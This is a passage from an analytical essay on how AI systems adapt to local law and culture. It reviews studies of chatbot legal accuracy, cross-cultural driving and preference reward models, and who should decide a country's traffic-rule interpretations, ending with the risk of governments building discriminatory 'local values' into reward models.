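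The wording of the prompts may have contributed. At least three of the English prompts contain American usage ("labor" twice and "antitrust" once), but three prompts out of 60 can't account for 74.5 percent. The Mandarin prompts are all in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Repeating the audit in traditional characters would show whether the models respond to the language or to the script.

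An earlier experiment, Engel's *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?* (2024), suggests that the language of the prompt, like the choice of country, can change how a model expects a case to be decided. Engel gave GPT-3.5 a dispute between a caterer and a customer. The caterer had agreed to serve guinea fowl at a wedding for 90 euros a head, but bird flu pushed up the price of poultry and the caterer now wanted 120. Engel asked a hundred times in each language how a court would decide, without naming a country. The model predicted that the court would adjust the contract in more than two thirds of its answers in German, about half in English, a little over a third in French and hardly any in Italian.

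These answers partly track the law. Germany's civil code allows a court to adjust a contract when circumstances change, and German courts have long been relatively willing to do so. French law traditionally did not allow this, but a 2016 reform gave the affected party a right to ask for renegotiation, so the French answers may reflect older texts. Engel also found that the four countries rank in nearly the same order in surveys of how much people trust one another. The model may have learned the law, or how people who write in each language tend to think about bargains. Engel chose GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, because newer models gave nearly the same answer every time.

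### The right statute with the wrong contents

In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts about housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that revealed the location. They then told three commercial models that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked them to answer it, cite an exact provision and summarise that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

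Functionalism, a standard technique in comparative law, starts from a practical problem instead of a particular statute. This is useful here because two countries may solve the same problem with very different kinds of law. For example, a tenant who wants a deposit back has the same problem in all three cities.

Errors appeared in 45 percent of replies for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. Major errors appeared in 24, 37 and 46 percent. The models date from late 2024, so these rates are out of date, though the ranking of the cities may not be. The rates also overstate how often a user would have received bad advice. For example, one model correctly said a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but the lawyers recorded a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection.

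Curran and colleagues suspect that models know the law of large jurisdictions better because more people write about it. Their best evidence comes from within Australia. Errors appeared in 39 percent of the replies that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. Jurisdiction size may not be the whole explanation, since the first act covers employment and the second housing, and housing law caused more errors in the other cities too. But the difference between the two subjects was much smaller in Los Angeles and London.

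California's law may also be easier to cite. The replies about Los Angeles drew on only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London, since California gathers much of its law into a few big codes. But the replies about Sydney drew on 62 laws, fewer than those about London, and had more errors.

In nearly all of the errors, the models named a real law but misdescribed it or cited the wrong section. Users can easily miss these mistakes because a quick check will confirm that the law exists. Much Australian law has English roots, so some of Sydney's errors may be correct statements of English law attributed to an Australian statute. The lawyers checked whether each summary was accurate but didn't look for the source of the errors.

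### What would separate Watson from Legrand

Watson's view suggested that systems would borrow most from the best-documented and most prestigious donor. The English half of the chatbot audit fits this well. In the Mandarin half, American law almost disappears from the replies, which doesn't fit the prediction if it means a single donor for the whole world. The Mandarin half does fit a narrower version, in which the donor is the country whose law is best documented in the language of the question. That version depends more on accessibility than on prestige. Because it was formulated after seeing the results, it needs a fresh test, perhaps in Spanish or Arabic, where several countries share a language and no single one obviously dominates.

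The driving results fit the other prediction drawn from Watson, that technical rules keep usable content across borders. The stop sign rule is highly technical, and one sentence of text was enough to recover most of the performance lost in Japan. But the prediction was about how many local ratings an adapted reward model would save, which nobody has measured.

The same result is weak evidence against Legrand, even though more text seems to have closed the gap. His view led to a prediction about *people* in two countries who judge the same scene under the same words. The driving benchmark used the handbook both to help the model and to mark its answers, so a model that read the handbook well would score highly even if drivers in Tokyo disagreed with it. Comparing how raters in Delhi and London judge a scene like the Indian zebra crossing would test that prediction better.

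Both Watson's and Legrand's views can explain the bad scores in Japan when no rule was supplied. The models may have fallen back on rules that were easier to find, as Watson's view suggests, or interpreted the sign using assumptions formed elsewhere, as Legrand's suggests. The difference between the English and Mandarin results is just as ambiguous, because a language comes with both a body of legal texts and a way of reading them.

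Repeating Engel's caterer experiment could help distinguish these explanations. The original supplied no law, so the Italian answers may have differed from the German ones because the model recalled different rules. Researchers could add the German provision on changed circumstances to every prompt, translated into each language, with an instruction to apply only that provision. They would need a current model and many disputes, including some close calls. If the answers converged, the missing text would explain the original difference, as Watson's view would suggest. If the model still adjusted the contract in German but not in Italian, it would be giving the same rule two meanings. That would be much closer to what Legrand describes, although the researchers would first have to rule out a bad translation.

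## How far local data restores local meaning

Giving models Japan's traffic rules restored most of the accuracy they had lost on Japanese road signs. But no handbook records everything drivers expect of each other, so engineers also try to learn local expectations by recording how people drive or asking which answers they prefer. Based on the transplant effect, adaptation of this kind was predicted to matter more than the choice of donor. The experiments so far concern highway driving and the manners and opinions of chatbots, so they test local custom more than local law.

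### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

Engineers who use *inverse reinforcement learning* look for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, instead of choosing the reward themselves. If drivers repeatedly slow down to stay far from other cars, for instance, the inferred reward should give distance a high weight.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to move a driving model from Germany to China and the United States. They write the reward for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as

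$$R(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+w_2\phi_2(s,a)+\dots+w_{12}\phi_{12}(s,a)$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature of the action, and each weight $w$ is how much drivers in a place care about that feature. Suppose there were only two features, progress and closeness to the car behind, and changing lanes added 3 units of progress and 2 units of closeness. With a weight of 1 on progress and −2 on closeness, the reward for changing lanes is $3-4=-1$, so the driver stays in lane. If the weight on closeness is −1 instead, the reward is $3-2=1$, and the driver changes lanes. In the real model, a neural network learns the features, and they don't come with names like these.

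The procedure has three steps.

1. Set all twelve weights to 1 and train the network on the full German recordings, so that it predicts how drivers accelerate and steer.
2. Freeze the network, which Lu and colleagues call the driving archetype.
3. Adjust only the weights, which they call the driving culture, until the predictions match drivers in the new country.

Fitting twelve numbers took only 1.33 percent of the Chinese recordings and 2.2 percent of the American ones. One measure was time to collision, the number of seconds before a car would hit another if neither changed speed. The table gives the typical error in seconds, compared with what the recorded drivers did.

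| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, weights refitted | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| local model, 80 percent of the local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| local model, 30 percent of the local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

Refitting the weights removed about two thirds of the error in China and over nine tenths in the United States, though the American error in acceleration rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46 m/s². The comparison with the local models is less useful because they were a different kind of neural network. To find out what the German data contributed, the team would have to train its own design from scratch on the same 1.33 percent of the Chinese data.

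A shared set of features with different local weights is close to the common concepts and local settings that Watson's history suggested. The result is slightly better than the prediction drawn from his work, which was that the savings would shrink for anything that depends on custom.

It is less clear that the weights describe a culture. The German cars mostly drove between 54 and 162 km/h, while those in China and the United States mostly stayed below 90 km/h. The Chinese recordings come from a dataset that its makers used to study traffic jams. Germans also drive slowly and close together in traffic jams, so the weights may partly reflect congestion. Comparing drivers from the three countries in equally dense traffic would help separate the effects of culture and congestion.

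The model could not have learned much law either. Lu and colleagues count compliance with traffic rules as part of driving culture, but they report no measure of it. Their model's only inputs are the car's own speed and acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions. It receives no data on signs, speed limits or lane markings, so it can't distinguish a legal lane change from one across a solid line.

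### Five hundred hours of American driving

Wayve, a British company that trains one model for every country, makes a larger claim about local data. *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that its model approached its British performance after 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. According to EV Magazine, Wayve first tested the model in America without any American training. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and 400 more hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Wayve also says that pass rates in tests of four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short ramps rose significantly between 10 and 500 hours.

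Wayve reported these figures itself, as multiples of a "performance" it did not define. A 40-fold improvement could mean going from one kilometre between mistakes to 40, or from 100 to 4,000. The pass rates also don't show whether passing required a full stop before turning right on red.

A model trained in a country without right turns on red apparently learned to make them from a modest amount of driving. This is some evidence that local data can supply a missing behaviour quickly. It is weaker evidence that local data can teach the limits of the rule, since more driving around San Francisco would not teach the model to wait in Manhattan, where the turn is generally prohibited.

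### Preferences from seven countries

Developers of language models can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries talked to chatbots, often about controversial subjects, and scored the answers. For each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada), they further trained a general reward model on data from 85 percent of the country's users and tested it on data from the rest. A model was right if it gave the higher score to the answer the user had preferred.

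Their method, SCPO, changes the training in two ways. It discards most comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the user, since those teach little about the country. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight of

$$W=\min\left(e^{(r(y_+)-r(y_-))/\beta},\,1\right)$$

where $r$ is the general model's score, $y_+$ is the answer the user preferred, $y_-$ is the one the user rejected, and $\beta$ controls how fast the weights fall. With $\beta=1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model scored the rejected answer 0.5 higher, and only 0.05 if it scored it 3 higher. The reasoning is that a mild disagreement probably reflects local taste, while an extreme one is more likely to be a mistake or an outlying view.

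Oh and colleagues tried this with two general reward models, an older one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries.

| Local training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| ordinary training on all local comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| best version of SCPO | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 7 points over ordinary training comes from Mexico, where one version of SCPO raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 60.9 to 67.7 percent. The version with the best average gained only 2.5 points there. Across all seven countries, SCPO's average gain over ordinary training was 1.3 points with OpenAssistant and less than 0.2 with Tülu 3.

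These results don't fit the prediction about donors very well. Tülu 3 with no local data did slightly better than the OpenAssistant model did after ordinary training on all the available data. SCPO reversed the order by less than a point. The starting model therefore mattered about as much as the adaptation. But this is only a rough substitute for a comparison between donor countries, because the two models differ in size and general quality and neither represents a particular country's law.

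Oh and colleagues also ran a test limited to the comparisons on which a country's users disagreed with the general model, which therefore scores zero by definition. After ordinary local training, the OpenAssistant model agreed with the users in only 27 percent of these comparisons, and after the best version of SCPO in 29 percent. A score of 100 percent wouldn't be desirable, since some of these users will have clicked on the wrong answer or held a view that few of their compatriots share. When the team trained the model only on disagreements, without the weights, it reached 63 percent on this test but fell to 47 percent on the full one, which is worse than chance.

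The weighting would also be a bad fit for law. A general reward model for driving might score turning right on red 3 points above waiting, because most of its raters live where the turn is legal. Raters in Manhattan correctly prefer waiting, but SCPO would give each of their comparisons a weight of 0.05. For traffic rules, this would suppress the cases where local law differs most from the law elsewhere, though playing down extreme disagreement may be sensible for opinions.

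### Answers written by language models

Human judgements are expensive, so two other teams relied on language models for most of theirs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions about everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The team produced the right answer by giving a strong language model a reference text about the culture in question, and the wrong ones by giving models a text about a different culture, such as American or Mexican customs for a question about China. Many of the wrong answers are therefore deliberate transplants that might be fine advice elsewhere.

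The best existing model picked the right answer 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues then checked what the scores depended on. They changed the central cultural fact in some answers, and in others they only reworded the sentence, translated it, or removed the phrase that named the culture. A good reward model's scores should change a lot when the fact changes and hardly at all after the other edits. The strongest models met this standard, but the scores of weaker ones changed more with the wording than with the substance.

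The team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a language model to write criteria suited to the culture before it chooses between answers. Training rewards the model for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more likely. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. The score for an existing training method also rose, from 54.6 to 75.5 percent, when the team retrained it on their data in a comparable setup. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the data, with a few points from the criteria.

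*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model for situations where nobody states the relevant custom. It took 1,636 cultural norms from three existing collections and used language models to turn them into scenes from 19 cultures. In one scene, colleagues in a German office give someone a farewell present. According to the norm, the person should open it in front of the group. General reward models preferred an answer in which the person thanks everyone warmly and opens it later in private, which is polite but goes against the norm. CRISP's reward model chose the answer in which the person opens it in front of the group.

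The team had various language models respond to each scene and another language model score the responses from 1 to 5. The reward model learned from pairs of responses with different scores. Yuan and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 16 responses to new scenes. On their own test, their 4-billion-parameter model's picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.83 for the best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 3.60 for random picks.

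The same language model scored the training responses and graded this test, so part of the gain may come from learning that grader's preferences. CultureForest, a benchmark with its own grading, is a better check, although some of the same researchers built it. On CultureForest, CRISP's picks scored 60.2 and random picks 56.9, while every general reward model scored slightly below random. Choosing answers by a general standard of quality can apparently make them less appropriate locally.

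Yuan and colleagues also used CRISP to train chatbots. One small model's score on their test rose from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 with an additional reward for basing its answer on the relevant norm. But training with the cultural reward alone worsened a chatbot's answers in scenes where it had already identified the norm clearly before training. The additional reward reduced this damage. Engineers who adapt a driving model to a new country should therefore also check that it still follows the local rules it followed before.

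### Telling the model which country it is in

The easiest method, *cultural prompting*, uses no local data. A developer instructs a model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models with 24 questions about work, family and society. They collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country, and used the averages to score the model on six scales developed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They then added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's published scores.

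When no country was named, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming the country reduced the total distance for every model except Llama 3.1, whose total rose. DeepSeek-V3.1's total over six countries, for example, fell from 1,037 to 792 points. The results also differed by country.

| Country named | Change in the models' total distance from its scores |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
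| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. Luther and Brown interpret this as the United States dominating how the models represent Western culture. A developer who relied on this instruction to make the answers more French would have made them less French by this measure.

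However, the scales can exaggerate small differences. The formulas multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so a change of one point on a single question can move a country's score by up to 40 points. Luther and Brown found that one or two questions produced most of the variation on each scale. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to the name of a country.

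A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about France, while training on new judgements from French people can add to it. The studies don't show which works better, because no two of them used the same measure of success.

### What counts as correct

The word "local" covers several different standards in these experiments.

| Study | A model is right if it matches |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | what drivers did in the recordings |
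| Oh and colleagues | the answer a user from the country scored higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | an answer a language model wrote from a text about the culture |
| Yuan and colleagues | a language model's judgement of what a listed norm requires |
| Luther and Brown | a country's average answers to a survey |

As a second test, Oh and colleagues compared their reward models' scores with the distribution of people's answers to opinion polls, where 100 would mean identical distributions. SCPO raised the average similarity over four countries from 83.0 to 89.7. But the team included only countries where SCPO had already done best on the user ratings, and even among those, similarity fell slightly for Australia.

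A model's agreement with local people does not show whether it has kept the content of a legal rule. In Germany's trial of right turns on red for cyclists, the rule required them to stop first, but only 6 percent did. A reward inferred from their riding would contain almost no duty to stop, and the resulting model could match local behaviour in about 94 percent of cases while ignoring one of the rule's main conditions. A model that always stopped would meet that condition but match the cyclists in only 6 percent of cases.

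Legrand's point that the same result can come from different reasoning applies here too. When drivers keep to 100 km/h, inverse reinforcement learning can attribute this to respect for the limit or to a wish to save fuel.

Labels from a language model have a different weakness, which is that they can repeat errors in the reference text. If the text on Singapore wrongly stated that drivers may turn left on red unless a sign forbids it, a model would copy that into the right answers, and a reward model trained on them would get full marks for repeating the mistake. DriveOPD's gains on Japanese road signs have the same limitation, since one handbook supplied both the training material and the correct answers. Human checks help only if people can judge independently of the text. Zhang and colleagues asked students to review a sample from CARB, and the students agreed with each other on 72 percent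 of the right answers. But they could see the original reference texts, so they were partly checking whether an answer matched the text.

The experiment with altered answers suggests a more direct test for law. Engineers could take a clip of a car turning left at a red light in Sydney and edit it to add or remove the sign that permits the turn. A reward model that has learned the rule should score the two versions very differently. If the engineers changed only the colour of the car, the score should barely change. A lawyer could devise a similar pair of clips for each condition and exception in a rule, and the results would show which parts of the rule had kept their meaning in the new country.

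### What a national average hides

Suppose that in two countries, 60 percent of ratings favour answer $A$ over answer $B$. In the first country, everyone is undecided and picks $A$ six times out of ten. In the second, 60 percent of people always pick $A$ and the other 40 percent always pick $B$. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both countries the same gap between the scores, $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, so they get the same reward model. That model describes people in the first country well but matches nobody in the second, just as the pooled ratings from Buffalo and Manhattan matched neither city's rule. Engineers could tell the two countries apart by asking each person to choose between $A$ and $B$ several times.

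Luther and Brown's comparison has a similar limitation because it uses only averages. A model that gave nearly the same answer 50 times could score as well as one that reproduced the full range of opinion in a country.

Some labels in CARB cover more than one country. "Arabic" stands for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, "Spanish" for Spain and Mexico, and "English" for the United States and Britain. A shared label may work for some idioms, but a driving model with a single English label would have to learn one rule for Americans, who drive on the right, and Britons, who drive on the left.

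Other national labels may rest on very few people. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 respondents and kept 15 percent of the users for testing, so a country just above the minimum would have about three test users to represent it. The conversations were in English, even those from Chile, Mexico and Israel, so the users may not have been typical of their countries. The team warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities.

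The driving data suggest how much drivers within a country can differ. Lu and colleagues sorted the drivers in each country into three equal groups, from conservative to aggressive, by speed and acceleration. In the Chinese recordings, the average speed was 2.3 m/s in the most conservative group and 15.1 m/s in the most aggressive, a difference of 12.8 m/s. The American averages were 3.1 and 12.8 m/s. Matching groups in China and the United States never differed by more than 2.3 m/s. Sorting drivers partly by speed guarantees some difference between the groups, and a driver classed as conservative may have been stuck in a jam. Even so, a car tuned to the average Chinese driver in these recordings would be much too fast or much too slow for the traffic around it.

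## Who decides what a country's rule is

When a human driver makes a rolling turn at a red light in Buffalo, a police officer may write a ticket, and the driver can ask a judge whether New York's statute requires a full stop. With a reward model, somebody scores the rolling turn before the car reaches the junction, and every car trained on that score will tend to handle the turn the same way. The power to set the score could belong to the company that builds the car, a panel of local experts, a public body that publishes machine-readable rules, or the courts.

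### The company

At present, the company that develops an automated car mostly decides how it interprets a country's traffic rules. Garrett, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Automated Driving Systems Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information*, a plan for the US Federal Highway Administration, that developers generally build their interpretation of the rules into the code for the roads and conditions where their cars will operate. This is practical because the company knows what its cameras can detect and can correct a bad interpretation of a rule without waiting for a legislature.

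But a company also profits more from some readings of a rule than from others. Suppose a robotaxi saves three seconds by rolling through a turn instead of stopping fully, and each of 10,000 robotaxis makes 40 such turns a day. If the company treats the full stop as optional, its fleet gains about 333 hours of driving time daily, and people outside the company might never learn that it chose this reading.

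Cost can also keep a company from learning foreign rules properly. In Gasgoo's *Exporting Smart Driving* (2026), a report on Chinese carmakers abroad, an executive at the software firm KPIT China says clients ordered many projects to collect driving data overseas but often cut them. They put selling cars first and disabled driver-assistance features abroad or activated only some of them. A Huawei specialist suggests one supplier could train a base model in Japan and share it among several carmakers. That would be cheaper, but all of those carmakers' cars would then follow one supplier's reading of Japanese law.

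Even when a regulator finds a fault, it may let the companies propose the first solution. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, describes a letter that the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, sent to developers of driverless cars in July 2026. NHTSA warned of "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders, for example by driving into emergency scenes or blocking ambulances. The letter set no performance standard, and NHTSA asked the developers to propose solutions.

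### A panel of local experts

Ullrich and colleagues make expert ratings central to their per-country design. They suggest that countries could develop their reward models separately from carmakers, but leave open who would pay and who would be responsible. A panel independent of carmakers has less reason to favour a convenient interpretation of a rule. It can also judge scenes that no statute describes well. Officials told Garrett and colleagues that breaking a traffic law can sometimes be acceptable, for instance to get past an incident. An experienced local driver can probably recognise such a case more easily than a legislator can define it.

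The panel's main weakness is that it has no authority over the law. Traffic police and cycling instructors are both local experts but might score a close overtake quite differently, so whoever appoints the panel has a large influence on the rule. Averaging the scores would only hide the disagreement. The panel could publish its members' names, the legal provision behind each rating and any dissents, which would give critics something specific to challenge. Even so, a company fined for a turn the panel had approved probably could not use that approval as a defence.

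### A public database of traffic rules

A public body has a better claim to authority, especially if the legislature appoints it, and it could give every company the same rule on the same day. The American plan, published in July 2024, describes a database for this purpose. In the prototype, a car sends its latitude and longitude, and the database returns the jurisdictions at that point, which may include a city, a county and a state. The car can then request the driving situations that each jurisdiction regulates, such as a right turn at a red signal. The database links each situation to the text of the local rule and the relevant signs and signals. The demonstration covered two rules, turning right on red and using the left lane of a freeway.

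Garrett and colleagues say their plan involves no "explicit interpretation or extension" of traffic rules. But someone has to decide which situations a sentence of law covers, and they expect a qualified human analyst to do this. They also describe a service that would return "interpreted regulations", meaning data on who may perform which manoeuvre under what constraints. Most people would call this interpretation. As a sensible check on the analyst, one person would create a record, a second would validate it and a third would approve it. The database would also keep a history of changes.

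Vague rules are harder to handle, such as the one in the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, that a driver must not follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". The database could deliver that sentence to a car, but the company would still have to choose a distance, and a police officer could stop the car for following too closely. The plan leaves out drivers' manuals, which often give more specific advice, because they are not law. Garrett and colleagues accept that a car might therefore violate human drivers' expectations about following distance.

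They list four possible operators:

- state and local governments, each supplying its own rules
- the US Department of Transportation or its contractor
- an association acting for public agencies
- private companies working to common standards

Whoever ran the database would have to keep it current, and past experience suggests this would be hard. The committee that wrote the Uniform Vehicle Code no longer exists, and the code was last updated in 2000. Road agencies also warned that a digital record of every sign and signal would quickly become unmanageable, since some agencies already maintain their sign databases poorly.

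### From a public database to an industry standard

The database seems to have remained a prototype. *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, October 2024) sets out how interested groups could agree on a common data format. Garrett, Ma and Monteiro called the process "hypothetical" and noted that the groups were not yet working together on a format. They left open who would start the process and who would bring the groups together. The groups would also have to decide whether to include only the text of statutes or to add rules for interpreting them or standard interpretations. A standards organisation would eventually take over revisions.

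Since then, much of the visible activity has come from industry and the vehicle-safety regulator. In June 2026, the engineering standards organisation SAE International published *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems*, a method for turning traffic rules into testable requirements that companies could apply consistently. It also covers checking that the requirements remain appropriate over time. In July, Fischer reports, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to develop a national performance standard for automated vehicles. The Transportation Secretary had already called for "a single national standard", according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

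A performance standard could specify how reliably a car must detect a pedestrian, but it would not by itself determine whether the car may turn right on red in Manhattan. The Department of Transportation has also asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws on automated vehicles, though it isn't clear whether this would affect ordinary traffic rules. The United States therefore seems closer to having a shared method of interpretation than a public list of interpretations.

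European organisations have had similar ideas. Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, in a project for European road authorities, expect digital traffic rules to help automated vehicles operate safely. In Britain, the transport technology society ITS UK has called for a "Digital Highway Code", according to Traffic Technology Today's *ITS UK recommends a digital highway code for CAVs*. The code would define how automated vehicles and the road users around them should behave. It would go further than the American database because its writers would have to interpret the rules openly.

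### Courts after the event

Unlike the others, a court can settle a dispute about a statute with a decision that binds both the police and the company. It also hears both sides argue about a real event, with evidence about the weather and where the pedestrian stood.

Its main weakness is delay. If 1,000 cars each make 20 legally doubtful turns a day and the first case takes 550 days to reach a judgment, the cars will have made 11 million such turns by then. Many disputes will never reach a court, because paying a small fine is easier than contesting it. After a judgment, engineers still have to decide which other scenes resemble the one in the case. Officials told Garrett and colleagues that court decisions don't always lead to changes in the statute, so a database of enacted law might miss the judgment.

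Advance rulings could reduce the delay. Tax authorities in many countries already tell taxpayers how they will treat a planned transaction. A road authority could do the same for a company that submits a video clip and a proposed score, and publish its answer so competitors can use it too. Courts could still overrule the authority, but companies would no longer have to guess on their own how it interprets the rule.

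### The careful driver in Britain and China

In their legislation on self-driving cars, Britain and China both compare the car with a good human driver instead of deciding in advance how each traffic rule should be read.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary sets safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A self-driving car must also be able to travel legally, which the Act defines as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The company responsible for an authorised car must ensure it keeps meeting these requirements, so it has to update the car when traffic law changes. The minister therefore sets the general standard, and the company is the first to interpret individual rules.

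China has announced its first mandatory safety standard for cars that can drive themselves under specific conditions, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human input in designated environments. The systems must be as safe as "a qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same task. If the driver of a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car must carry out a predefined manoeuvre to reach the safest possible state.

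Two state agencies, one for market regulation and one for standards, approved the Chinese rules and would presumably handle any revision. Because the comparison with a human driver is general, manufacturers have to work out what that driver would do at a particular junction, at least until a regulator disagrees. A new traffic law would not change the wording of the comparison, so manufacturers would have to notice the law and retrain their cars.

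A United Nations forum has adopted much the same standard. Automated vehicles must match or exceed "a competent human driver", according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting the vehicles' performance after deployment. The EU, the United States, China, Japan and Britain all support the rules.

The three descriptions are nearly interchangeable, but Legrand would expect people in different countries to imagine different drivers. Even within one country, a "competent" driver could mean an average driver or one who would pass a driving test. A car that copied the average American driver might roll through a right turn on red, while one that copied a driver taking the test would stop. The international agreement on wording doesn't settle which driver a reward model should copy.

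### Updating the target

Suppose a state that allows right turns on red bans them from 1 January. Engineers with a ratings-based reward model would have to find the affected scenes, collect new ratings, retrain the reward model and then the car, and check that nothing else had changed. The work is much easier if each rating is stored with its date and the rule behind it. Otherwise, the engineers must search the whole collection for scenes with red lights.

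The timing of the switch matters too, because a car that switches in December will hold up traffic by refusing a turn that is still legal, and one that switches in February will make illegal turns for a month. The engineers could prepare both versions and switch between them at midnight. The American database would help because it could record the dates on which each rule applied.

Garrett and colleagues think traffic rules probably change too rarely for cars to need updates in real time. Emergencies are an exception. Fischer describes a bill in Congress that would let authorities order automated vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, giving them two minutes to comply. Nobody can collect ratings and retrain a car that quickly, so the order would have to reach the car as an instruction that overrides what it has learned.

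In common law countries, a court usually states what the law already was, so its judgment may show that the old ratings were wrong from the beginning. Enforcement may change without any announcement. To detect such changes, a panel could rate the same 200 scenes again every year. If scores for rolling turns fell sharply while the others stayed the same, the engineers would know where to collect new ratings.

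### Borrowing law to do harm

All these arrangements assume that whoever interprets the rule wants to get it right, but a government may want a harmful rule. A *malicious legal transplant* is foreign law borrowed in order to do harm, for example to let one group impose its norms on another unnecessarily. At least one party to the borrowing must recognise the harmful use, so a transplant that merely works badly does not count.

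Fascist Italy's racial laws of 1938 are one example. Scholars disagree about how much they owed to Italy's own colonial policies, but many point to the influence of Nazi Germany, with which Mussolini wanted a closer alliance. Another is the Indian Penal Code of 1860, which made homosexual acts a crime under British rule. In India such acts may previously have brought social rejection or a small fine, but not criminal punishment. Other British colonies adopted the provision.

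Such laws spread for several reasons. A simple rule that someone has already written down is easy to copy. The borrowing government may want an alliance or foreign aid, and a majority can use the foreign example to justify oppressing a minority. The label "malicious" is most useful for clear cases. It is open to abuse, since people who dislike free-market business law or European human rights judgments could apply it to those too.

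### Harm in the name of local values

A national reward model could serve the same purpose. Suppose a government requires every chatbot in the country to train on an official reward model of "local values". Of its 100,000 ratings, 800 give low scores to answers that describe a minority religion sympathetically. Those ratings are 0.8 percent of the data, so they would hardly affect a test of average accuracy. The government could also require self-driving cars to be trained with a penalty for driving towards a demonstration. A neighbouring government could then copy the whole reward model in an afternoon.

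The copied preference could be harsher in practice than a borrowed statute. Police officers can decline to enforce a cruel law and judges can read it narrowly, but a trained model would apply the preference in every conversation unless someone intervened. Intent would also be harder to prove, because a government could blame thousands of anonymous raters for a biased reward model, whereas legislators vote on a statute in their own names.

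Testing for harm is therefore more practical than proving malice. An auditor could submit the same question about two religions, or the same street scene with the pedestrian in different clothes, and compare the scores. A law may sometimes justify a difference in scores, but the government would have to identify and defend that law.

If developers responded to this danger by refusing local control and using the same norms everywhere, the donor country's norms would stay in place. Chatbots that have to give a single answer in English mostly assume American law, though people in Toronto and Sydney did not vote for it. The Indian Penal Code also illustrates the risk, because its harmful norm came from the foreign ruler and displaced a milder local one.

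The reply is right that a model without local control is not neutral, but that doesn't mean the national government should have that control, since the minority is local too. The phrase "without need" in the account of malicious transplants suggests judging a national rule by whether people need to share it. Drivers all need to keep to the same side of the road, so a national authority has good reason to impose one. A government has a much weaker case for building a single answer about how to pray or whom to love into every model, because people don't need to agree on those questions.

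A country could protect minorities by publishing the ratings, reporting minority raters' scores separately and allowing courts to order the removal of discriminatory ratings. These safeguards work only if the courts are independent and the government is willing to obey them. If a government intends to harm minorities, a foreign developer's best option may be to withhold its model, though the government may then train its own.
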